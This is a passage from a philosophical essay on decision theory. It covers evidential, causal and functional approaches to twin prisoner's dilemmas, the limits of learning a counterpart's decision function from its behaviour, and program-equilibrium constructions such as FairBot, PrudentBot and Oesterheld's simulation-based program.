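She could avoid the loss by choosing a policy before any letter arrives. At that point, whether she is disposed to pay is no evidence about termites, and with one house in ten infested, a policy of refusing saves her $900 on average. Oesterheld favours deciding this way, based on what the agent knew before she received the new information. This approach also handles the postal worker case, because a player who resolves in advance to ignore forecasts can still treat her resolution as evidence about the other players. However, she sometimes has to act against the evidence she now has. Once she has the letter, she refuses to pay even though refusing is then conclusive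 evidence that she has termites.

The tickle defence can also prove too much. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the version of evidential theory that uses it to justify smoking also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent who knew her own mind well enough to foresee her decision would learn nothing about her twin by making it. An evidential agent will smoke and also cooperate with her twin only if she knows her desires before she knows what she will decide. Most people are probably in that position most of the time, since knowing that they want the money is easier than foreseeing what they will conclude about a prisoner's dilemma.

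Her beliefs about herself can also mislead her. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent choosing between $1 and $100 who believes that she takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has disrupted her brain, in which case she needs a $1,000 check-up. An evidential agent takes the $1, and so never finds out that she could have had the $100 without a check-up. Her probabilities a and b could go wrong in the same way if she believes that she cooperates only when her judgement has failed, because she will then not expect a clear-headed twin to cooperate along with her.

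### Why a causal theorist defects against a proven twin

Suppose the agent has conclusive proof that the other player is her exact twin. On Lewis's view, she should still defect, because the proof gives her no influence over her twin's choice. Once she has decided to defect, she can infer that her twin will defect too, but defecting is still the better act. She believes that cooperating would have earned her nothing, rather than a million, because her twin would still have defected.

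The dispute is about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues the causal side using the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An agent sees that the second box is empty. If someone asks what she would get by taking only that box, the natural answer in English is an empty box. He grants that when the predictor is very reliable, there may be another reading of the question on which she would get a million, but he thinks the ordinary reading remains available.

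Schwarz also rejects the charge that causal theorists imagine the impossible. When they suppose that the agent takes one box, they can also suppose that her decision function returned "one box" and the predictor got it wrong. This works for a fallible predictor, but less well for two deterministic machines running the same program on the same input, because only a malfunction could make one cooperate while the other defects.

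A causal theorist does care when the twin came into existence. In another of Oesterheld's stories, the agent learns that tonight a powerful being will make 19 atom-for-atom copies of her, and that tomorrow all twenty will play the donation game for a thousand times the usual stakes. If she can bind herself today to cooperate, she should, because that will cause every copy to cooperate and earn her $38,000 instead of $5,000. She will have no such reason tomorrow, and she would have none today if the copies had been made yesterday. The copies are equally similar to her in each case, so she has to verify when they were made.

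### Concern for the other player

Causal theorists still have to explain why cooperation so often looks sensible. Schwarz suggests that agents can cooperate because they care about each other. In his example, Twinky and her clone have been arrested. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish Twinky confesses. But if she minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she wants the lowest total, and silence never raises it. If the clone stays silent, Twinky's silence makes the total two years instead of ten, and if the clone confesses, the total is ten either way.

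In the million-dollar dilemma, cooperating costs the agent $1,000 and gives the other player $1,000,000, so she should cooperate if she cares about him even slightly, valuing a dollar of his at more than a tenth of a cent of her own. The evidential agent needed a − b to exceed the same threshold, one in a thousand. The two thresholds also match in the donation game, where both are 5/38. Whenever cooperating loses the agent a fixed amount and gives others a fixed amount, concern for them can replace correlation with them as a reason to cooperate, and she doesn't need to know how they think.

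Schwarz would rather build a causal agent who cares about others than a functional agent, and he refers readers to Brian Skyrms and Simon Blackburn for accounts of how such concern could evolve. This doesn't solve the twin dilemma as stated, because the dollars there already stand for everything the agent values. Schwarz accepts that and says a selfish agent should defect. Another drawback is that an agent who cooperates out of concern will cooperate even with someone she knows is going to defect, whereas an evidential or functional agent will not.

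Functional theorists answer that selfish twins who cooperate end up richer than selfish twins who defect. Schwarz replies that this depends on what we compare. If two agents face counterparts who have already made the same choice as each other, the agent who defects does better. If we compare whole lives, including which dilemmas each agent is likely to face, selfish functional agents may do better in a world like ours.

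Following functional decision theory can also leave an agent worse off when she shares an algorithm with someone else. In Schwarz's case *Procreation*, having children would make the agent miserable, and she has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, she would probably never have been born, and she would rather exist miserably than not at all. So the functional agent has children and is miserable. A causal agent doesn't have children, and neither does an evidential agent, because she already knows that she exists.

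A commenter objected that if every generation's choice were tied perfectly to the next, some first ancestor would have had no such reason to have children, and the family would never have begun. Schwarz answered that he never meant the tie to be perfect. The case still works with an imperfect tie, and the functional agent would have a happier life if she discovered that her father had used some other theory.

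## What observing a counterpart can and cannot show

Suppose an agent who follows functional decision theory can watch her counterpart before she chooses. She might look up his past games, or set him a series of problems and compare his answers with her own. If their answers always agree, she may conclude that he shares her decision function and cooperate with him. To do so, she must first infer from his past answers what he will do in the dilemma itself, and then infer from their agreement that his choice depends on her function. Observation can fail to support each inference, for different reasons.

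### Moore's theorem

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked how much anyone can learn about a machine from its behaviour alone. His machines have a finite number of internal states, and the current state and the input together determine the machine's output and its next state. An experimenter who can't look inside can only feed the machine inputs and record the outputs. As *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains, Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some different machine would have produced the same record, although a further experiment would tell the two apart.

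The proof is that a finite record might fill in the complete table of a small machine or only part of the table of a larger one, and nothing in the record excludes the extra states. Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a counterpart who cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. A machine with two states can do this, but so can a machine with 200 states that counts the rounds and defects in every round after the 100th. The record fits both machines. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) mentions alarm clocks and time bombs as familiar machines with a hidden counter, and concludes that the very next output of any black box could be a complete surprise.

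Observation can therefore show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. Fields also restates the theorem to say that no finite record proves that all the answers in it came from the same system. So when a counterpart is tested through a screen, someone else might take its place halfway through, and the answers couldn't rule this out.

Fields stresses that scientists can still build and test models. They just can't assume that a model is complete. Likewise, an agent can act on the hypothesis that her counterpart shares her function, provided she gives some credence to the alternatives.

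### When the number of states has a known limit

The experimenter can learn much more if she knows from some other source that the machine has at most n states. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) explain in *Black Box Checking* that if two such machines differ at all, they differ on some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs. She can therefore learn everything the machine will ever do by trying every sequence of that length, provided that she can return it to its starting state before each one and that it always responds to the same sequence in the same way.

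The number of move sequences an agent must try rises very quickly with the number of states her counterpart may have. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the counterpart receives one of two inputs each round, since the agent either cooperated or defected. If the counterpart has at most two states, the agent needs to try only the eight possible sequences of three moves. With at most ten states, she needs to try 524,288 sequences of 19 moves, and with at most 200 states, more than 10¹²⁰ sequences.

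Clever testing can't avoid this growth in the worst case. Peled and colleagues illustrate this with "combination lock" machines, which behave normally until they receive one particular sequence of inputs. Any wrong input sends the machine back to the start. Similarly, a counterpart might cooperate until the agent's last 20 moves match a secret pattern, and defect from then on. There are 1,048,576 possible patterns of that length, and the agent gets no hint that she is close to the right one.

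Her task is easier if she knows her own table, because she then only has to check whether the counterpart conforms to it. The number of inputs this takes depends mainly on how many more states he might have than she does. If she has ten states, the best method needs roughly 2,000 inputs when she knows that he has no more than ten, and about four million when he might have twenty.

Peled and colleagues describe combination locks as pathological. If a machine's table is random, a fairly short test will almost always reveal a fault, although the tester still needs an exponentially long one to be certain there is none. This is encouraging if the counterpart has no reason to hide anything, but a counterpart who hopes to defect while the other agent cooperates has every reason to behave like a combination lock.

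An agent can learn an upper limit on the number of states her counterpart can have only from knowing how he is built, because his behaviour can only show a minimum. That limit may be too high to be useful. A program confined to one kilobyte of memory, for example, can be in 2⁸¹⁹² different states. For programs with unlimited memory, no general procedure can decide whether two of them always agree, even for someone who can read both. If the agent knows no upper limit and a long test finds no difference, she can still conclude that either her counterpart matches her or he has more states than some number that grows with the length of the test.

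### Three hundred matching answers

An agent who only wants a good bet can settle for a statistical result. Suppose she draws problems at random from a large collection, and she and her counterpart answer each one separately. If they would disagree on a fraction d of the collection, the chance that they agree on all n problems she draws is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

If two agents disagree on 1 per cent of a collection of problems, the chance that they agree on all 300 problems drawn at random from it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. If they do agree on all 300, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that they disagree on less than 1 per cent of the collection. After n matching answers and no disagreements, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 matching answers.

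This result covers only problems like the ones she drew. If they all involved sums below $100, he may still reason as she does about small sums but differently about a million dollars. The trials must also be independent, which they aren't if he remembers the earlier problems and is waiting for the one that matters. Peled and colleagues could assume that the tester resets the machine whenever she likes, which isn't possible with a person.

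The difficulty of the problems also matters. If they are so easy that an ordinary stranger agrees with her 99.9 per cent of the time, a stranger would match all 300 of her answers with a probability of 74 per cent, so a perfect record is very weak evidence that a counterpart is more than a stranger. On problems where strangers agree with her only half the time, ten matching answers are 1,024 times as likely to come from a perfect twin as from a stranger.

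A counterpart might also match her answers on purpose. He can simply copy them if he sees them. Otherwise, he might build an accurate model of her, answer as the model does while the stakes are low, and defect when the million dollars is on offer. He would pass every test for her function because he does compute it, but his choice in the dilemma wouldn't depend on its output.

Testing a genuine twin causes a different problem, because it changes what the tester knows. After 300 problems, she knows that his answers always matched hers, while he may know only that someone has been asking him questions. They are now running the same function on different inputs, and it might output "cooperate" for the agent who gave the test and "defect" for the one who took it.

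Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that they would rather have the agent choose a policy, which assigns an act to every possible set of observations. This would help exact twins, because a single policy can assign cooperation to both the tester and the tested player. A neutral third party could also run the tests and send both players the same report. But neither remedy gives the agent a complete test. When she finally chooses, her input includes the results of all the trials, and no trial could have shown how her counterpart responds to that input.

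### Two explanations of the same agreement

Suppose she has overcome all of this and knows that her choice and her counterpart's will match with a probability of 99 per cent. She still has to know why they would match, because this could come about in at least two ways.

In the shared-function model, both players compute the same function. As far as she knows, it is equally likely to return "cooperate" or "defect". She does what it returns. He does too, except that 1 per cent of the time he does the opposite by mistake.

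In the upbringing model, the players grew up in the same home but reach their decisions in completely different ways. Half of all homes make children trusting and half make them suspicious. Her upbringing gave her a way of deliberating that ends in cooperation if the home was trusting and in defection if it was suspicious. He follows a rule he picked up at home, either "trust people" or "trust nobody", without deliberating, and he too slips 1 per cent of the time. She doesn't know which kind of home they had.

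Both models predict that in about 495 of 1,000 such pairs both agents will cooperate, in 495 both will defect, and in ten they will split, five each way. Yet a functional agent with the million-dollar payoffs should choose differently under the two models. In the shared-function model, an arrow runs from her function to his choice, so he cooperates with probability 0.99 if she sets the output to "cooperate" and 0.01 if she sets it to "defect". In the upbringing model, arrows run from the home to each of them. Setting her output cuts the arrow from the home to that output, so his chance of cooperating stays at one half.

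| | Shared function | Common upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the choices match | 99 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Functional value of cooperating | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Functional value of defecting | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Evidential value of cooperating | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Evidential value of defecting | $11,000 | $11,000 |

The functional agent cooperates in the shared-function model and defects in the upbringing model. The evidential agent cooperates in both, so it doesn't need to tell them apart.

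A longer record of choices won't help the functional agent. Any list of outcomes is equally probable under both models, so it doesn't change her credence in either. With these payoffs the uncertainty matters little, because cooperating is the better bet even if she gives the shared-function model a chance of just over one in a thousand. It matters more with the less lopsided payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where cooperating requires a credence of about 44 per cent. Someone who begins at 30 per cent will then defect while someone who begins at 60 per cent will cooperate, and observing even a million pairs would give neither a reason to change her mind.

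### Three experiments

Causal theorists also have to explain correlations that have more than one possible cause. If smokers get more cancer, smoking may cause cancer, or a lesion may cause both. An experimenter can find out which by tossing a coin for each volunteer and having those who get heads smoke. The coin has no connection with the lesion, so if both groups have the same cancer rate, smoking doesn't cause the cancer. Pearl's methods for finding causal structure draw on experiments of this kind, but nobody has comparable methods for finding shared functions.

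The agent could instead randomise her own act by tossing a coin. In the shared-function model, matches then fall from 99 to 50 per cent, because her act no longer comes from her function while his still does. They also fall to 50 per cent in the upbringing model. If they stayed at 99 per cent, she would learn that her act was somehow influencing his, perhaps through a spy or a thin wall. The experiment is a good test for that kind of influence, but twins in separate rooms don't have it, and nobody claims that they do.

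She learns more by changing the problem for both players. She can raise the reward for defecting in steps and note when each of them switches to defecting. In the shared-function model, they switch at the same point, even if that point is unusual. The man who follows the rule "trust people" never switches, so this experiment distinguishes the two models as specified.

Matching answers across different problems don't exclude a richer version of the upbringing model, in which his home gave him a separate rule for every problem she thinks of trying. But such a coincidence becomes less likely as the agreement gets more peculiar and detailed, and a shared procedure soon looks like the better explanation. If his rules matched her answers to every possible problem, he would in fact be computing her function, at least as Yudkowsky and Soares define it. Changing the problem therefore gives her the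 best evidence she can get from behaviour about which function he computes. It lets her compare what the function returns for different problems, but she never sees what would have happened if it had returned something different for the problem she is in.

A defender might reply that medical trials have the same limitation. No patient both smokes and abstains, so doctors compare patients who are otherwise alike. The agent could similarly try to compare problems that are almost alike. Suppose a trivial detail, such as the colour of the room, changes her function's output from cooperation to defection. She could then choose the colour by coin toss to randomly vary the output.

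But she has to decide whose room to paint. If she paints only hers, her function receives a new input and his does not, so his choice stays the same even if he is a perfect twin. If she paints both rooms and both choices change, the colour may have affected two different functions separately. In a medical trial, a coin toss that decides who smokes is informative because it affects cancer only through smoking, whereas the colour affects her counterpart's choice directly because he sees it himself.

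Finally, if the players are programs, she can replace the code of one of them. If she rewrites her own code, she will act differently, but a twin in another room will not change. A predictor who scans her new code before filling the boxes would make a different prediction, so this experiment can distinguish a predictor from a twin. If she rewrites the original program before anyone copies it, both copies change. This shows that the copies have a common source, but not that they run the same algorithm, since moving two children to a different home before they grow up would also change them both.

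Each experiment the agent runs either changes something physical or gives the function a different input. Pressing other keys on a calculator gives the answer to a different sum, and replacing its chip can produce a machine that doesn't add. Neither makes 6288 + 1048 equal 7337 instead of 7336. A functional agent wants to know what would change if her function had a different output for her present input, and no experiment can change that output.

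### What if I used a different function?

An agent who can replace her code might decide by asking what would happen if she made her choices using some other function, which is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of their theory that works this way. An agent who follows it goes through a list of functions, works out how well she would do with each, and then behaves as the best one would. The function she actually uses is the one that goes through the list, and it isn't on the list.

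Imagining that she runs a substitute function doesn't avoid the impossible supposition in Newcomb's problem. The predictor studied the function she really uses, so she still has to imagine that function behaving like the substitute. The twin dilemma has the same difficulty. If she imagines running a function that cooperates, her twin is still running the old one. She would have to either imagine the old function cooperating too, or expect her twin to act the same way whatever she does, and so defect.

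### Schwarz's doubts about impossible suppositions

Schwarz is not convinced that anyone can suppose a mathematical falsehood in the way the theory requires. Mathematicians usually do so to reach a contradiction, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive an absurdity, and conclude that there isn't one. In this kind of reasoning, whatever follows from the supposition counts as true under it, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. So if we falsely suppose that the theory recommends taking both boxes, we can conclude that the opaque box is empty and also that it contains a million dollars.

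He also doubts that the agent's probabilities would still make sense. Under the supposition, she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since she needs it to compare payoffs. But elementary arithmetic implies that her function returns its actual output, so she would be certain of the premises of a valid argument and certain that its conclusion is false, which the laws of probability do not allow.

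Schwarz's third worry is that it isn't obvious what else has to change when we suppose that a function has a different output. People are fairly good at imagining that a particular event at a particular time went differently, but a function's output has no time or place. Someone who supposes that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 has to decide whether 6289 + 1048 is still 7337. Similarly, Schwarz asks whether we may hold the theory's answer to one problem fixed while supposing that it answers another differently. If not, the theory might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation.

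This worry applies to twins. When the agent supposes that her function returns "defect" in this dilemma, she has to know whether near-copies of that function, or versions that receive slightly different inputs, return "defect" too. The founders' comparison with unproved conjectures doesn't help her, because a mathematician who considers such a conjecture isn't supposing something known to be false.

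Schwarz wonders why functional decision theory needs an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in her present problem. Such agents could easily exist, even if they don't follow the theory.

### Kocurek's two readings of "my algorithm"

The philosopher Alexander Kocurek develops a similar idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He points out that "my algorithm" can mean two things in a sentence about what might have been. Similarly, if 7 won the lottery, in one sense the winning number could have been even, because another number could have won, but 7 itself could not have been even.

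"If my algorithm had recommended defecting" is ambiguous in the same way. On the *de re* reading, which Yudkowsky and Soares adopt, the phrase is about the particular function the agent has, and that function could not have returned anything else. On the *de dicto* reading, it is about whichever function she would have had, and she could have had one that recommends defecting.

Kocurek thinks the *de dicto* reading suits most people better because they can't inspect how they make decisions and so don't know which function they have. When they suppose that it recommends an act, they are partly supposing which function it is. He argues that this reading gives the verdicts functional theorists want in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion problem, and Death in Damascus, though he is a causal theorist and accepts those verdicts only for the sake of argument. He doesn't apply the reading to the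 twin dilemma.

The two readings are equivalent for an agent who is certain that she would have the same function whatever it recommended. Kocurek says that few people are ever in this position, though years of therapy, a series of brain scans, or complete confidence in a particular decision theory might put them there. A program that can read its own source code may well be in this position, and he notes that the theory's developers had artificial agents in mind from the start. Programs are also the agents most likely to have exact copies, so the reading that avoids impossible suppositions may be unavailable to the agents with the most use for the theory.

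Kocurek replies that Schwarz's worry about probabilities rests on confusing the words an agent uses inside a supposition with the words a theorist uses to describe her. Inside the supposition she may give full probability to a sentence of the form "A and not A", because her "not" there needn't mean what it ordinarily means. The theorist, whose own "not" keeps its usual meaning, can record this without breaking any law of probability.

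Kocurek favours the view that supposing something impossible means considering a different way of using one's words. Supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337, for instance, would mean considering a language in which the plus sign stands for a slightly different operation. The agent works out what would follow by looking at the reasonable ways to reinterpret her terms. Kocurek concedes that what counts as reasonable varies with the context, so the approach doesn't fully solve the problem.

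This seems a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't tell the agent whether she has a twin. Suppose she uses F for her own function and H for her counterpart's. If she reinterprets F so that it returns "defect", H is unaffected, even if both letters name the same function. If she had used F for both, her counterpart's choice would have changed with hers. The result depends on whether she used one letter or two, and she can't choose correctly unless she already knows whether the functions are the same.

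Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents could learn by trial and error which dependency graphs earn them the most. This might work in some settings, but it would fail to distinguish the two models with equal statistics. If a program compares its past results, it will find that cooperating earned $990,000 on average and defecting $11,000, in both models. If it experiments by choosing at random, it will find that defecting earns $1,000 more, again in both. The results differ only if a designer tries out a new graph on every copy of the program at once. In the shared-function model the counterpart then changes too, provided he is one of the copies, and the designer has detected that the two players have the same source.

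### Copies, siblings and aliens

The *de dicto* reading may turn dependence into a question about common origin, which ordinary evidence could answer. Suppose an engineer writes a program on Monday and copies it onto two machines that night, and the copies play a prisoner's dilemma on Tuesday. One copy considers what would have happened if its algorithm, whichever it was, had recommended defecting. Both copies would defect if the engineer had written a program that recommended it, but the other copy would still cooperate if someone had altered only this one on Tuesday before the game.

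The answer depends on when the difference would have arisen. A common rule for judging such conditionals keeps history unchanged for as long as possible. This favours a change on Tuesday, after the copying, in which case the copy should defect. The copy can justify cooperating only by tracing the difference back to a time before the copying.

If it does so, its question becomes empirical. Records can show when the copying took place and whether anyone has altered either machine since. An engineer can change the original, make new copies and check that both behave differently from the old ones. Pearl's methods work here because the original program is an ordinary cause of what both copies do. For copied software, this would be an advance on a theory that assumes the graph.

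But the same method also links the decisions of people whom a functional theorist wants to treat as independent. In the upbringing model, if the agent's home had been suspicious, she would have had an algorithm that recommended defecting, and her counterpart would have had the rule "trust nobody". If she traces the difference back to the home, she expects $990,000 from cooperating and $11,000 from defecting, as an evidential agent does. She therefore cooperates, even though her counterpart's way of deciding has nothing in common with hers.

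Kocurek avoids this result in the smoking lesion problem by pointing out that the agent's algorithm doesn't cause or explain the lesion. He lets the algorithm change while everything before it stays the same. This works for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor examines the algorithm before making the prediction, but not for a twin in another room, whose program isn't an effect of the agent's. On this version, the agent can no longer treat her copies' choices, or her sibling's, as depending on her own.

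She could keep the copies and drop the sibling by also holding fixed that her counterpart has the same algorithm as she does. Then whatever algorithm she imagines having, he has too. This gives the verdicts that functional theorists want. But she must already know that the algorithms are the same, and she needs a reason to hold that fact fixed rather than the code actually on his machine. An arrow in the dependency graph would have given her both the knowledge and the reason.

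Twins that arose independently are a harder test. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that separately adopt the same theory of rational choice. On the *de re* reading, a human who faces one of these aliens supposes that their common function returns "defect", in which case both would defect. On the *de dicto* reading, she supposes that she has a different algorithm, perhaps because human history took another course, which would have changed nothing on the alien's planet. So she defects, the alien reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

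Someone who expects to meet only relatives, neighbours and copied programs might accept that loss. It would be serious for anyone who hopes to cooperate with agents in distant parts of the universe, because those agents share no recent history with them. It would also remove one of the founders' reasons for distinguishing subjunctive dependence from the effects of a common cause.

A defender of the *de dicto* reading could reply that both species adopted the theory because it is a good one. If good reasoning had favoured a different theory, both the humans and the aliens would have adopted that one. This reply restores the connection between them. But what good reasoning favours presumably could not have been different, any more than the sum of 6288 and 1048 could, so the human is again supposing something impossible.

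## What reading a counterpart's code can establish

If the counterpart is a program and the agent can read its code, she may be able to work out what it would do in situations it has never met, which no record of its past behaviour could show her. Game theorists study this possibility in program games, where each player submits a program that takes the other's code as input and chooses an act on the player's behalf. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different one.

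### A program that cooperates only with its own text

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the best-known example, although other game theorists had found it in the 1980s. The program compares the other program's text with its own, then cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Tennenholtz traces the idea to John von Neumann, who pointed out that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read.

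Suppose both players in the million-dollar dilemma submit this program. The texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets $1,000,000. A player who submits anything else gets at most $1,000, because the other player's program will defect, so neither player has a reason to switch. Each program reads a text identical to its own, so the two also run the same function on the same input, which a twin and the player who tests him do not.

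If one programmer adds a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips, the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets $1,000. Andrew Critch points out this weakness in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). In Filan's *49* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld says that an extra space would have the same effect, as would writing the same rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". A programmer could list several acceptable texts, but the list would cover only the variants she had thought of.

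Filan notices that adding the comment changes the program's function, because each version compares what it reads with its own text. The original program cooperates when given the original text and defects when given the commented text, while the commented program does the reverse. The two functions match only under a relabelling that swaps the two texts, so the programs are not exact functional twins that the text comparison fails to recognise.

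Programs that compute the same function can still choose differently when they play each other. Call Tennenholtz's program A. Let program B contain a stored copy of A's text and cooperate if and only if the other program matches that copy. A and B give the same output for every text they could read. But when they play each other, A defects because B's text differs from its own, while B cooperates because A's text matches the stored copy. A's owner gets $1,001,000 and B's owner gets nothing. The programs compute the same function but receive different inputs, as happens in any program game where the two texts differ.

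Even identical texts don't guarantee identical acts. Tennenholtz extends his program to other games by having all the players submit the same text, which assigns an act to each player by number. If someone submits a different text, the others punish him. This threat can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the minimum the others could hold him to, which is $1,000 in the million-dollar dilemma. Two identical programs could therefore sustain an arrangement in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates only 0.2 per cent of the time, so that player 1 expects $2,000 and player 2 expects $1,000,998.

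### Rice's theorem

Tennenholtz's program can't be repaired by comparing what the programs compute instead of how they are written, because Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can make that comparison. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Computes the same function as mine" is a property of this kind.

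No procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they always make the same choice. Take any program M and build a new program that counts the characters in its counterpart's code, runs M for that many steps, and defects if M has stopped by then. Otherwise it cooperates. The new program always reaches a decision, but it cooperates with every counterpart only if M never stops. A procedure that could tell whether it always makes the same choice as a program that always cooperates could therefore tell whether M ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every M.

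The theorem still allows proofs that two particular programs agree. Mergesort and quicksort provably agree, because a list of numbers has only one ascending arrangement. Anyone reading programs A and B can see almost at once that they compute the same function. A programmer who wants others to trust her program can write it so that such proofs are easy, and one who wants to hide a defection can make it depend on a computation whose result nobody can predict. An agent who reads code therefore needs a policy for programs whose behavior she can't determine.

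She can also replace an unanswerable question with a similar one that she can check. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example. Its programs need to determine whether another program's choice depends on that program's private random numbers. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for this, so they check whether the other program reads those numbers while it runs. The check is stricter than necessary, because a program might read a number and ignore it, but it always gives a usable answer about a run that finishes.

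### Two programs that simulate each other

The agent needs to know only what her counterpart's program will do when given hers as input. The obvious method is for her program to run the counterpart's program on that input and copy the result. This works against a program that always defects, because the simulation returns "defect" and her program defects too. But if the counterpart uses the same method, each program simulates the other simulating it, and so on without end, so neither returns a decision.

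*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this regress by having programs prove things about each other. Its simplest agent, FairBot, searches for a proof in formal arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

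When two FairBots meet, both cooperate if each can prove that the other cooperates, and both defect if neither can. Which of these happens follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under this theorem, if a formal system that includes arithmetic can prove "if sentence S has a proof in this system, then S is true", it can also prove S. The system can therefore prove that a proof of S would guarantee its truth only when it can prove S anyway. This is surprising, because we would expect a trustworthy system to be able to prove this for every sentence.

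Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates", let B be the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates", and let □A mean "A has a proof". Vladimir Slepnev first found the argument, which has three steps.

1. By the way FairBot works, □A implies B, and □B implies A.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part. So □(A and B) implies □A and □B, which by step 1 imply A and B.
3. Arithmetic can carry out steps 1 and 2, so it proves "if 'A and B' has a proof, then A and B". By Löb's theorem, it proves "A and B".

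Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. The programs don't need to have the same text. They can be written in different programming languages and, under mild conditions, can search for proofs in different formal systems.

A small change to FairBot's rule reverses the result. Suppose a program defects if it finds a proof that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Replacing "cooperates" with "defects" in the three steps shows that two such programs both defect. This happens even if they are exact copies with full access to each other's code, and even though their rule sounds at least as friendly as the original.

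### Refinements of FairBot

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, even though defecting would earn it more. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, and compare it to being friendly to a cold virus that had no choice about how ill to make its host. Before cooperating, their improved program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It looks for this second proof in a stronger system that also assumes arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, it could not prove that a FairBot's search for a proof will fail, because an inconsistent system proves everything.

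A third program, which Critch devised with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will too". This is close to the question that a functional agent asks about her twin, but the program gets a sensible answer without a general theory of what follows from impossible suppositions. Such suppositions cause trouble because, in logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. A program that could prove it was going to defect could therefore prove anything about what would follow if it cooperated. If arithmetic proves only truths, this program's rule ensures that no proof of its defection exists, because such a proof would also prove the "if" sentence, and the program would then cooperate.

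FairBot as described so far can't be run in practice, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist would never end. A practical version has to stop searching at some point, for example after checking every proof of up to a million characters. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that two FairBots with limits still cooperate, provided that the limits are high enough. Each can prove that the other will find its proof without tracing the other's entire search, which would take far more than a million characters to write out.

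Searching through that many proofs would still take an impossibly long time. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answer "In a word, no, not yet." They mention the length of the computations and the assumption that code is exchanged with perfect reliability, so that the code each player discloses is the code that actually runs.

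### A small chance of cooperating outright

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids the regress without using proofs. His program cooperates immediately with some small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program with its own code as the input and copies the resulting action.

Suppose two players submit this program with ε at 5 per cent. Each time the program runs, it has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it simulates the other player's program, which does the same in turn. The resulting chain contains 20 runs on average, and fewer than 1 in 100 chains are longer than 100 runs. The chain ends when a program cooperates without starting another simulation. The program simulating it copies that move, as does every program above it, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the method to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that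 begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

The drawback is that the program cooperates with a defector with probability ε. In Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player who always defects against the program therefore expects 4ε + 1(1 − ε), or 1 + 3ε. As long as ε is at most two thirds, this is no better than the 3 he would get by cooperating. With ε at 5 per cent, he expects only 1.15.

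Simulation has a practical advantage over proof, because it requires only running the other program. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

| Program | When it cooperates | Against a reworded version of itself | Against a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz's | The texts are identical | Defects | Defects |
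| FairBot | It can prove that the other cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | It can also prove that the other would defect against a constant defector | Cooperates | Defects |
| "If I cooperate" program | It can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Oesterheld's | With probability ε, and otherwise if the other does in simulation | Cooperates | Cooperates |

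Oesterheld shows that any two of the last four programs cooperate with each other, given small adjustments to PrudentBot. For example, his own program cooperates with FairBot whenever FairBot cooperates with it, and FairBot cooperates whenever it can prove that his program does. So if there is a proof that his program cooperates, it does. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so both programs cooperate, even though FairBot searches for proofs, his program runs simulations, and neither contains anything like the other's procedure. None of the four cooperates with Tennenholtz's program.

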